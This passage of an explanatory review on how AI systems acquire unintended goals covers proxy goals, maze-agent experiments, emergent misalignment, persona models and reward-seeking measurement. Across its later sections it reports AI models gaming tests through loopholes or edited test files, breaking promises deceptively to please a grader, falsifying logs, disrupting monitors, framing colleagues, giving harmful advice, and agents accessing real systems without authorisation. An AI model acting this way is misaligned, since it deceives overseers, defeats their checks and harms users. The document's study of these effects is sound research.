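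This saving requires a fairly stable relationship between the proxy and the reward, but not a perfect one. A slightly wrong goal may still earn more reward than the right one if it leaves the agent enough extra computation for planning. Complex environments should favour proxies more strongly, because there is more reasoning to save and more proxies are available. Penalising a network for long computations might discourage it from becoming a mesa-optimiser, but if it became one anyway, the penalty would favour a proxy goal.

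Better planning can even make a wrong goal more harmful. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that uses one learned model to predict the results of its actions and another to judge how good those results are. Improving the first model should reduce the agent's blunders. But if the second model is systematically wrong, the agent will also get better at reaching outcomes the developers didn't want.

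Finally, an agent may learn to pursue a proxy before it learns to pursue the intended goal, because gradient descent is unlikely to develop a component that is useful only in combination with parts that don't yet exist. To pursue a proxy, an agent needs to predict how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the intended goal, it may also need to know how the proxy affects that goal, and this knowledge isn't useful until the agent can influence the proxy. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect agents to become good at pursuing proxies before they become aligned, if they ever do. The argument is informal, and it doesn't imply that alignment will follow, since training has nothing to correct if pursuing the proxy already earns all the available reward.

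All these arguments are about goals that do equally well in training, or nearly so. But if the training signal is flawed, the intended goal may do worse than its rivals. Mallen and Shlegeris describe training as a process that strengthens whichever motivations lead to rewarded behaviour. If some of the tests for a coding task are wrong, a model whose goal is to pass tests will outscore one whose goal is to write correct code.

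Mallen and Shlegeris compare the way training selects motivations to updating beliefs on evidence. The reward is the evidence, and the prior includes everything else that makes some motivations more likely than others. They expect reward to be important but not decisive, because training never optimises behaviour perfectly. Parts of the prior may conflict. A bias towards simplicity could favour one general motivation that covers every situation, while a bias towards speed could favour many narrow habits that require little reasoning. It isn't clear which bias would be stronger in a large model.

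### The comparison with evolution

Like Yudkowsky before them, Hubinger et al. and Langosco et al. compare the learning of proxies to human evolution. Natural selection favours organisms that spread their genes, but people mostly want things like food, love and the company of others, and many now decide not to have children. In this comparison, natural selection is the training process, genetic fitness is the training signal, and human desires are the learned goals.

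Hubinger and colleagues call human evolution an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof that an optimisation process can produce capable agents with goals that differ from what it selected for. They don't expect the analogy to withstand close scrutiny, and they point out an important difference. Selection acts on DNA, which only indirectly determines the brain's structure, whereas gradient descent sets a network's parameters directly. Early humans also couldn't have discovered DNA through their senses, so to care about spreading their genes they would have needed an inborn model of genetics. That would have taken far more information to specify than a desire for food or a dislike of pain.

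Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, regards the concepts available to the learner as one of many differences between evolution and AI training. Natural selection couldn't have aimed human desires at genetic fitness, because people had no such concept until recently. Language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean from human text early in training, so later training could build on those concepts. Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic, acknowledges that a model can understand honesty without being motivated by it, and claims only that the early understanding makes the motivation more likely.

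This objection is strong for language models but weaker for agents that start from random parameters and learn about the world and the reward together, as the maze agents did. Carlsmith also thinks it quite plausible that researchers would find strange motivations in current models if they fully understood them. But simple training methods have produced fairly good behaviour, even on unfamiliar inputs. Carlsmith argues that anyone who treats models' failures as evidence that alignment is hard should also count these successes as evidence that it is easier.

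Other critics question whether evolution is evidence about AI. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, was responding to the claim that AI capabilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human capabilities did, but the objection also applies to goals. Two processes can look alike and have such different causes that the outcome of one isn't evidence about the other. Pope's example, discussed in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, is an imaginary car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. If this company makes decisions completely differently from other car companies, its failures aren't a reason to worry that the others will fail. The *Response* argues that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since the mechanism is never quite the same.

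The reply has some merit, but an argument from a past case is only as strong as the relevant similarities between the cases. Evolution and gradient descent both select on results, regardless of what an agent wants. This similarity shows that an agent's goals can diverge from what was selected for, but not how often they will. Fitness also changes with an organism's surroundings and rivals, and in this respect evolution is closer to reinforcement learning with several agents than to training on a fixed set of answers.

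Even if AI systems acquire proxy goals as people did, those goals may not be dangerous. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of hunger. Evolution made people care a great deal about eating enough, but they can now satisfy that desire fairly easily. An AI system with an unintended but easily satisfied preference might likewise cause little trouble, unless the best way to satisfy it was to get around its developers' control.

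### What maze agents prefer after training

Comparing many agents with different training histories is a more direct way to find out which goals a network acquires. Brown and Young (2026) did this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that had to reach a coloured shape in a small maze. An agent earned one point for reaching the shape, which ended the episode, and lost a tenth of a point for every other step. The three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals.

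Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, either red or black, which gave 96 more agents. Other agents trained in mazes that also contained a worthless distractor. In total, they trained 298 agents, from what they count as 190 unique training pipelines.

In the tests, each maze contained two objects. Adding one colour and two shapes gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if either, within 200 steps.

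The agents could have behaved erratically, since nothing in their training determined how they should choose between unfamiliar pairs of objects. Instead, their preferences were largely coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the probability of an agent choosing $A$ over $B$ depended only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

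No set of scores can describe an agent that prefers a red ring to a blue cross, a blue cross to a black diamond, and a black diamond to a red ring. For each agent, the researchers fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs that weren't near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. This fits the behavioural sense of having a goal, but it doesn't show that the network ranks objects internally, since learned reactions to shapes and colours could produce the same choices.

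Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour, but not always. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and was only weakly attracted to diamonds. Crosses had the most influence of any feature and black had the least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. In Langosco and colleagues' second maze, the agent usually followed colour instead. The feature an agent follows therefore seems to depend on the particular shapes, colours and images, so neither experiment supports a general rule.

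Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. One agent was trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross. It learned to value crosses but remained strongly attracted to blue things and to diamonds, though neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. The two-stage agents as a group showed the same pattern.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent developed less of a preference for a new one. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more but cared much less about crosses than an agent that had trained only on the red cross. Some agents' scores didn't drop when the goal changed, because the agents were already attracted to a feature of the new goal. Such an agent receives the correct reward in the second stage and performs well, but most of its motivation comes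 from the first stage.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

To predict these preferences, Brown and Young used a method they call latent policy gradients. They don't simulate the whole network, which has 4.8 million parameters. Instead, they represent an agent's preferences with ten numbers, $w$, and simulate how training changes them. An object's features form a list of zeros and ones, $\phi$, and its value to the agent is

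$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

The matrix $S$ determines how quickly agents come to value each feature, and how far training on one feature affects the value of others. Each stage of simulated training raises the value of the goal until it reaches a target, $1/\tau$. The constant $\tau$ reflects how much randomness remains in the agent's choices, so a higher $\tau$ means a lower target. If there is no distractor and the stage runs to completion, it changes the starting numbers $w_0$ to

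$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^2}\; S^{T}\phi$$

The fraction contains the gap between the target and the goal's current value. If the goal is already worth enough, nothing changes. The values of $w$ that make the goal worth exactly $1/\tau$ form a hyperplane, a flat surface in ten dimensions, and the formula moves $w$ to the nearest point on it. Each stage of training therefore projects $w$ onto a new hyperplane and leaves unchanged everything that doesn't affect the new goal's value, which is why old preferences persist.

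For example, suppose all features are equally easy to learn, every value starts at zero and the target is 2. An agent trains on a red cross and then on a blue cross:

| Stage | Red | Cross | Blue | Value of red cross | Value of blue cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| After the blue cross | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

In the first stage, red and cross each gain a value of 1, which is half of the target. The blue cross starts the second stage worth 1 because it is a cross, and blue and cross share the remaining 1 equally. Red keeps its value because the second stage has no red objects. The agent therefore still prefers the red cross, even though its most recent training rewarded it only for reaching blue crosses. In a maze with both objects, the model predicts that the agent would reach the red cross first about 59 per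 cent of the time, the blue cross first 36 per cent of the time, and neither in the rest.

Reversing the order reverses the preference, and the blue cross ends up worth 2.5. If the goals share no feature, as with a red cross and a blue ring, every feature ends up worth 1 in either order. Brown and Young likewise found that order could have a strong effect on their agents, but only when the goals shared a feature.

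Some features can also be easier to learn than others. If the entry in $S$ for crosses were 2 and those for colours were 1, training on the red cross would make cross worth 1.6 and red only 0.4. Training next on the blue cross would add only the remaining 0.4, of which 0.08 would go to blue. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned to expect food after one signal learns little about a second signal that is later presented with it. Brown and Young based their method partly on models of this kind of learning.

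A model with 57 constants was fitted to the choices of all 298 agents. In it, crosses had the greatest strength at 8.9, followed by rings and pluses at 6.1, blue at 4.8, red at 4.5, diamonds at 3.5 and black at 1.6. Red was stronger than diamonds, which accounts for the agent that trained on a red diamond and mainly learned to prefer red.

Excluding near-ties, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of cases. A version that used only the last stage of training was correct in 77.3 per cent, so an agent's earlier goals mattered. But a version that treated both stages as simultaneous was correct in 87.1 per cent, so in this experiment knowing which goals an agent had trained on was much more useful than knowing their order. One likely reason is that in half of the two-stage pipelines without distractors, the goals had no feature in common. Brown and Young also suggest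 that their model may not yet fully capture the effects of order.

The method did well on some kinds of training it hadn't been fitted to. With constants fitted only to single-stage agents, it predicted two-stage agents' preferences better than any alternative did. However, each agent had only one random seed, and earlier experiments with coloured shapes found that the seed alone can change which object an agent prefers. The average patterns are fairly reliable because there were many agents, but any one agent's history may not fully explain its preferences.

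### Selecting among policies a model already has

A pretrained language model can behave in many ways before reinforcement learning begins, and further training may mainly change which behaviour it shows. Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that imitated two characters, Alice and Bob. When they rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, the model behaved like Alice, who answered only those questions, and it stopped answering identical questions labelled B.

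The model's accuracy on A questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, close to the 65.1 per cent that the original model scored before it learned to imitate the two characters. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have restored an existing ability on A questions by selecting the character that used it. Training on B questions instead selected Bob and had the reverse effect. Training on A questions roughly doubled Alice's share of the responses, so it is slightly odd that accuracy didn't double too. The researchers attribute this to testing only the model's most likely answer, which exaggerated small initial imbalances between the characters. When they sampled answers at random in preliminary tests, accuracy rose from 30 to 60 per cent.

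They also analysed the process mathematically. Suppose a model contains $N$ fixed policies and follows policy $i$ with probability $w_i$. This weight depends on an adjustable number, $\eta_i$, for each policy:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{e^{\eta_1} + e^{\eta_2} + \dots + e^{\eta_N}}$$

Training can change only these numbers. If $r_i$ is the average training reward of policy $i$ and $\bar{R}$ is the average for the whole mixture, gradient ascent changes each number at the rate

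$$\dot{\eta}_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R})$$

Training increases the weight of policies that earn more than the average reward and decreases the weight of those that earn less. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy that earns less than the best one eventually shrinks to zero, which they call concentration. Concentration depends only on rewards in training, so a policy can win even if it behaves terribly outside training. Alice beat Bob because she answered the A questions, and her refusals on B questions didn't lower her reward.

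A second result is that when policies tie for the best reward, as happens when several goals fit the training equally well, the one that starts with more weight gains faster. This is because $w_i$ appears in the formula, and it means that a small initial lead can become a large one. Suppose three policies start with 50, 25 and 25 per cent of the weight, and the first two earn the same high reward while the third earns less. By the time the third has fallen to 7 per cent, the first has 70 per cent and the second has 23, so the first policy's lead over the second has grown from two to one to about three to one, even though both earn the same reward.

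The proof assumes that the weights are the same for every prompt. A real network could learn to answer as Alice on A questions and as Bob on B questions. That policy would have earned just as much reward in training, and a developer would prefer it. But the network didn't learn that policy when it was trained only on A questions. It had already seen two consistent characters, and rewarding one of them on half of the material made it adopt that character everywhere.

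The effect also appeared without the artificial labels. In another version, the two kinds of question came from different reading and science tests, and accuracy on the kind left out of reinforcement learning still fell to zero in every run. The result was less consistent when the policies differed in the language of their reasoning instead of their names. A model trained to favour the Chinese-reasoning policy sometimes reverted to English on questions with the other label, and occasionally answered them correctly.

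### From small experiments to frontier models

Frontier models also go through several stages of training, so preferences from an early stage could influence what they learn later. But Brown and Young's findings may not apply to them. The strong effect of shape partly reflects the type of image-processing network Brown and Young used, and they tested only one training algorithm, with at most two stages. Much longer training might weaken the effect of early preferences. Their method also requires a list of features in advance and assumes that the values of those features can be added together. This works for coloured shapes, but researchers have no comparable list for the goals that a language model might learn.

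The mixture experiments are more relevant in one way because they used language models, but they don't show how often ordinary pretraining produces policies as distinct as Alice and Bob. Barzdukas and colleagues varied the questions, the models and the way of identifying each policy one at a time, and found it difficult to change all three together.

Some evidence suggests that a model's starting point matters in practice. Mallen and Shlegeris observe that current language models stay fairly close to their pretrained behaviour even after reinforcement learning. Many probably finish training without learning some forms of reward hacking that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. Similarly, the mixture model can't reinforce a policy that has no weight. Mallen and Shlegeris expect pretraining to matter less as developers use more reinforcement learning.

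Early experiences during reinforcement learning could also have lasting effects. If a model tries a reward hack early on and gets penalised a few times, it may never try a subtler version that would have worked. Mallen and Shlegeris find this dependence on history somewhat plausible, and say it would make their approach of little use for predicting a model's motivations. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, identifies a more important omission. The approach doesn't account for models reflecting on their own motivations, which could change what they pursue.

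## Unintended goals in language models

Imperfect training sometimes makes language models behave badly in ways that nobody rewarded, but this doesn't by itself show that a model has learned an unintended goal. When Gopher asked for numbers it already had, or InstructGPT gave shoplifting advice, the model may only have been repeating a pattern from its training. A model with a goal should take different actions in different situations to achieve it, and change its behaviour when it learns of a better way to do so.

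Researchers' explanations of the bad behaviour mostly fall under three readings. Each predicts that a different kind of change would affect what the model does:

| Reading | What the model has learned | What should change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A goal of high scores | To do what it expects a grader to reward | New information about what the grader rewards |
| An adopted persona | To act like a character who behaves badly | Evidence that it is playing a different character |
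| Context-bound habits | To respond badly to inputs that resemble some of its training data | A different topic, wording or format |

The readings can overlap, since a model might play a character who wants high scores, and do so only on coding tasks. The difference between them matters for safety because a habit tied to one format may be harmless elsewhere, while a goal of high scores could produce new kinds of bad behaviour wherever a model expects a grader to reward them.

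### Broad effects of narrow training

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each one, a user asked for help and the answer was code with a security flaw and no warning or comment. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new coding tasks. It also started giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. These included a claim that AIs should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user fed up with their husband consider hiring a hitman.

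The researchers call this emergent misalignment. To measure it, they asked the models eight open-ended questions many times, had another copy of GPT-4o judge how harmful each answer was, and discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

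Several control experiments narrowed down the cause. Neither fine-tuning on secure code nor fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests had the same effect. In the most informative control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. These models didn't become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to express, not only on their content.

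Another experiment used number sequences instead of code. The researchers told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" while it continued nearly 15,000 sequences, then removed that instruction and fine-tuned a model on the results. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers too, mostly when the researchers worded their questions like the training data. Sequences that GPT-4o generated without the instruction had almost no effect.

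*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that fine-tuning on insecure code damages a model's existing safety training by eroding the internal structures responsible for alignment. If that were the whole explanation, a model with no safety training should be unaffected. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-Coder that had only been pretrained. It answered every question with code, so they placed their questions inside a small web program. The model gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code, and far fewer after training on secure code. This result is harder to interpret than the others because an answer in code can be both insecure and misaligned, like a script that displays the words "join my cult". But it suggests that the effect doesn't require erosion of safety training.

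The effect can also be fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once and protect them from relapse, but this depended largely on differences in answer length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) replies that the length mismatch was in the safe answers written for that experiment, not in the datasets of earlier work. If so, the finding casts more doubt on claims about how long a cure lasts than on the original result.

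Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as "diffuse" and not directed at a goal, and they distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation. This seems right for the evidence they present, because a model that says AIs should rule the world in one conversation and recommends a hitman in the next isn't obviously working towards a goal.

### A character learned from text

The persona reading explains why such different bad answers appear together. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) starts from the fact that pretraining teaches a model to continue text by all sorts of people and fictional characters. To do this well, the model has to represent their beliefs, aims and personalities. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which users talk to. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like.

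Bayes' rule gives an idealised version of this. If $x$ is a request and $y$ is the answer in the training data, then

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{helpful} \mid x, y)} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})} \times \frac{P(y \mid x, \text{malicious})}{P(y \mid x, \text{helpful})}$$

Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at one to a thousand, and a malicious character is ten times as likely as a helpful one to insert a security flaw into code when the user hasn't asked for it. Three independent examples of this would make the odds even. If the user had asked for the flaw, both characters would be about equally likely to supply it, so the odds would barely change. Gradient descent needn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the rule predicts the difference that Betley and colleagues found between training on unrequested and requested insecure code.

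Evidence also comes from inside the models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features that are easier to interpret. In four open-weight models, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Artificially strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. Adjusting features could also return misaligned models almost to normal. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

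Steering shows that the features affect behaviour, but a feature could represent harmful text in general rather than a character. *Story Imprinting* (2026) gives better evidence on this point. It fine-tuned models on stories whose characters had distinctive behaviours, then checked which behaviours the models picked up. In all five pairs of opposed behaviours, a model prompted to be a helpful assistant took on the behaviour of the assistant-like character. Prompting the model to be "Fred", who is dismissive and sarcastic, could reverse this preference. General harmfulness wouldn't explain why a model picks up the behaviour of the character most like the one it is prompted to be.

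The spread also follows a regular pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often fine-tuned models showed a trait on the kind of task they had trained on, $p_{\text{in}}$, and on other tasks, $p_{\text{out}}$. The two were approximately related by

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on a bell curve. If $a$ were −1.5 and $b$ were 1, for instance, a trait that appeared in 84 per cent of answers on the training task would appear in 31 per cent elsewhere, and one that appeared in 50 per cent would appear in 7 per cent elsewhere. Models from the Qwen and Llama families shared the same line. Training for less time mostly moved a model down the line, so the trait spread less mainly because the model had learned less of it in the first place. Restricting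 which layers of the network could change sometimes altered the slope, which means that the narrow behaviour and the broad one can partly come apart.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. The underlying network might only simulate the character, or it might have aims of its own and play the character to serve them. We can't tell which from emergent misalignment, since the Assistant's behaviour would change in either case.

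### Misalignment that depends on context

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that some models pass the usual tests but still misbehave when a question resembles their harmful training data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers changed "a road trip" to "a fishing trip" in a message from a bored user, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 4.3 per cent were misaligned.

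The team also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Earlier work had suggested that at least 75 per cent of the code examples had to be insecure for emergent misalignment to appear. With the standard questions, Dubiński and colleagues found very little of it even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code. The picture changed when they told the model to format its answer as a Python string:

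| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 22.3 per cent misaligned | 31.2 per cent misaligned |
| 90 per cent | 25.0 per cent misaligned | 43.3 per cent misaligned |

Without the formatting instruction, the rates of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o and below 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1 at every mixture up to 90 per cent. Training on good conversations afterwards was more effective than mixing them in. After 10,000 of them, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time in the Python format, still about ten times the rate without that format.

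Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 models trained on data from the control in which users had asked for insecure code, adding a note about preparing class materials to the questions. On average, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none from models trained on secure code. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect. A legitimate request seems to have prevented the misalignment in GPT-4o, but in GPT-4.1 it seems to have partly restricted the misalignment to situations that looked like the training data.

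Models sometimes respond to the wording of an instruction rather than its meaning. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, always with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The models nearly always said their name was Hitler when given the same instruction and the answer format used in training, and almost never did without an instruction. But telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also produced the Hitler persona at substantial rates. Results varied a lot between training runs.

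These results are good evidence that context controls when the bad behaviour appears, but weaker evidence that the behaviour is only a habit. The model trained on poisonous recipes had been shown no harmful answers about earning money, so repetition can't explain the ones it gave. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which would combine the two readings. This explanation fits the results well, but it may be too flexible, because a persona that switches on for fish or for a Python string can be made to fit almost any pattern of behaviour after the fact.

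Behaviour learned in one context sometimes spreads to others. In the Alice and Bob experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, rewarding answers to one kind of question also changed how the model handled the other kind. One possible reason the recipe models differed is that their fine-tuning included good behaviour in other contexts throughout, which favoured learning where each behaviour belonged, whereas the reinforcement learning in the Alice and Bob experiment covered only one kind of question.

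### Cheating that spreads

Insecure code and poisonous recipes are artificial examples of a bad training signal. Reward hacking is a more natural one, since ordinary training can reinforce it by mistake. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and others, 2025), which Betley and colleagues cite, found that training models to game harmless tasks could also cause emergent misalignment. Gaming a harmless task hurts nobody, so any harmful behaviour that follows has to come from something the model has generalised from the cheating.

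The models in those experiments learned from examples of cheating. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tested what happens when models learn to cheat through reinforcement learning. Their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, followed the design of an earlier Anthropic study but used open models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models hard programming problems and left three loopholes in the tests. One loophole let a program exit with a success code before any test had run. Most of a model's reward came from passing the tests, whether it solved the problem or used a loophole.

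In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat anyway under most settings. In another version, the prompt didn't mention loopholes, but the models had already trained on about 70,000 invented documents describing them. The two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models didn't.

The cheating spread unevenly. These are the results for the Olmo models that had read the documents, with two training runs each:

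| Model and run | Misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 2.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 3.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 2.1% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 2.7% | 15% | 15% |

For comparison, Golechha and colleagues trained the same models in the same way but with the loopholes closed. The larger model showed a clear overall increase in misalignment, but the smaller model's increase was less certain because its comparison model had also drifted slightly towards misalignment. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompts, the largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned.

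A broadly malicious persona should do badly on all these tests, so the pattern is evidence against the simplest version of that explanation. The pattern also doesn't support the explanation that the models aim for high scores, because training didn't reward them for framing a colleague, and the tests weren't designed to show whether they expected a reward for it.

### Reasoning about graders

If a model had a goal of high scores, it would benefit from thinking about how its work will be scored. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) looked for such thinking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the task describes, such as wondering whether there are hidden tests.

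Metagaming increased during this training, both on engineering tasks and on tests of alignment. The share of alignment tests in which the model recognised in its written reasoning that it was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, even though the training included no alignment tests. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, because in a task where the model could falsify a log to avoid penalties, metagaming increased steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

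The o3 versions differed from the emergently misaligned models. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no case in which the model took on a misaligned persona, and it gave no misaligned answers to some of the questions that reveal such a persona in other models. Successful reward hacking also remained very rare during this part of training. A model's attention to graders can evidently grow without a malicious persona or much successful cheating.

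But a model can think about a grader without wanting its approval. In one environment, the model considered more and more theories about what would earn reward, yet its rate of misaligned actions ended up about where it had started. The model's written reasoning may also be incomplete. Between the last of these versions and the released o3, metagaming in the log task fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for better reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In a task where the model could claim to have solved an impossible coding problem, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent.

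### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct test is to change what a model believes its grader wants and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Marks, Treutlein and others ran an early version in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They fine-tuned a model on documents about what reward models prefer, and the model then behaved in line with those preferences. The experiment shows that a language model can act on such beliefs, but because the researchers set out to build a model that would, it doesn't show that ordinary training has this effect.

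In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a measurement they could apply to o3. They fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, which said, for example, that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another. The documents never showed an AI following either preference, so the models couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

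Telling a model only about the grader didn't work in early trials. A model that wants to please users may infer that users like whatever the grader likes. The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority and trained two copies of each model. In the first copy, the grader wants a feature such as double quotes and the other authority doesn't. In the second copy, it is the other way round. If the first copy uses the feature in a share $p$ of its answers and the second in a share $q$, the measure is

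$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive result means the model follows the grader. The logarithms keep the effect visible even when a feature is already very common or very rare.

To check the method, the team trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right authority every time on short Python tasks. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for two of the models, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model having been trained from one that already favoured the grader. This is plausible, but it also means a small positive score should carry little weight.

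They then applied the method to four versions of o3 from the same training run that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while the balance between the other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task involving promises, but results were mixed on two other sets.

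The promise task is the most striking because it involves honesty and not just coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, and then finds that it can't finish the job without it. Højmark and colleagues gave an early and a late version of o3 documents in which the grader wanted the task finished and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader wants the task done | Broke the promise: grader wants honesty | $\Delta$ |
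|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version sometimes recalled both preferences in its reasoning, noted that breaking the promise was deceptive, and broke it anyway to satisfy the grader. Before it had read any documents, it broke the promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader wanted the task done, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. Its honesty changed most when it believed that honesty would score well. A second test, about falsifying records, gave a similar result.

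Models with a history of cheating were more sensitive too. Redwood Research had trained two models that learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred way of building lists by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so a narrow habit of editing test files wouldn't explain this difference.

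This is the best evidence so far for the first reading. A fixed habit alone would not explain why a model switches styles when it learns something new about a grader, and a malicious persona would not obviously explain its use of quotation marks. Turner, who argued that reward is not the optimisation target, had known of no reliable way to tell whether a model pursues reward if it doesn't tamper with that reward. This method provides at least a partial one.

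This result still doesn't show that o3 pursues reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards, whatever the reason. A model might do this because approval is its goal or because approval serves another goal, and the test can't distinguish the two. They also expect the tendency to vary with context. A model could take graders into account on coding tasks and hardly at all in conversation, which is close to the third reading. The trend also comes from a single training run, on versions of o3 without safety training. Fine-tuning on millions of words of false documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

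### What agents did in real incidents

Some evidence comes from outside planned experiments. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR judged that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to want to understand how their evaluation was scored, rather than to steal answer keys. This is consistent with a goal of getting high scores, but the agents could also have learned to investigate scoring only in evaluations of that kind.

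Anthropic reached a different conclusion about four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. It found that the models were reckless and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, but it found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task. In the most serious case, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. If Anthropic's account is right, none of the three readings is needed to explain the incidents. A model can do serious damage while pursuing its assigned task if training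 has taught it to finish tasks but not when to give up.

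## Why a learned goal could favour resources and self-preservation

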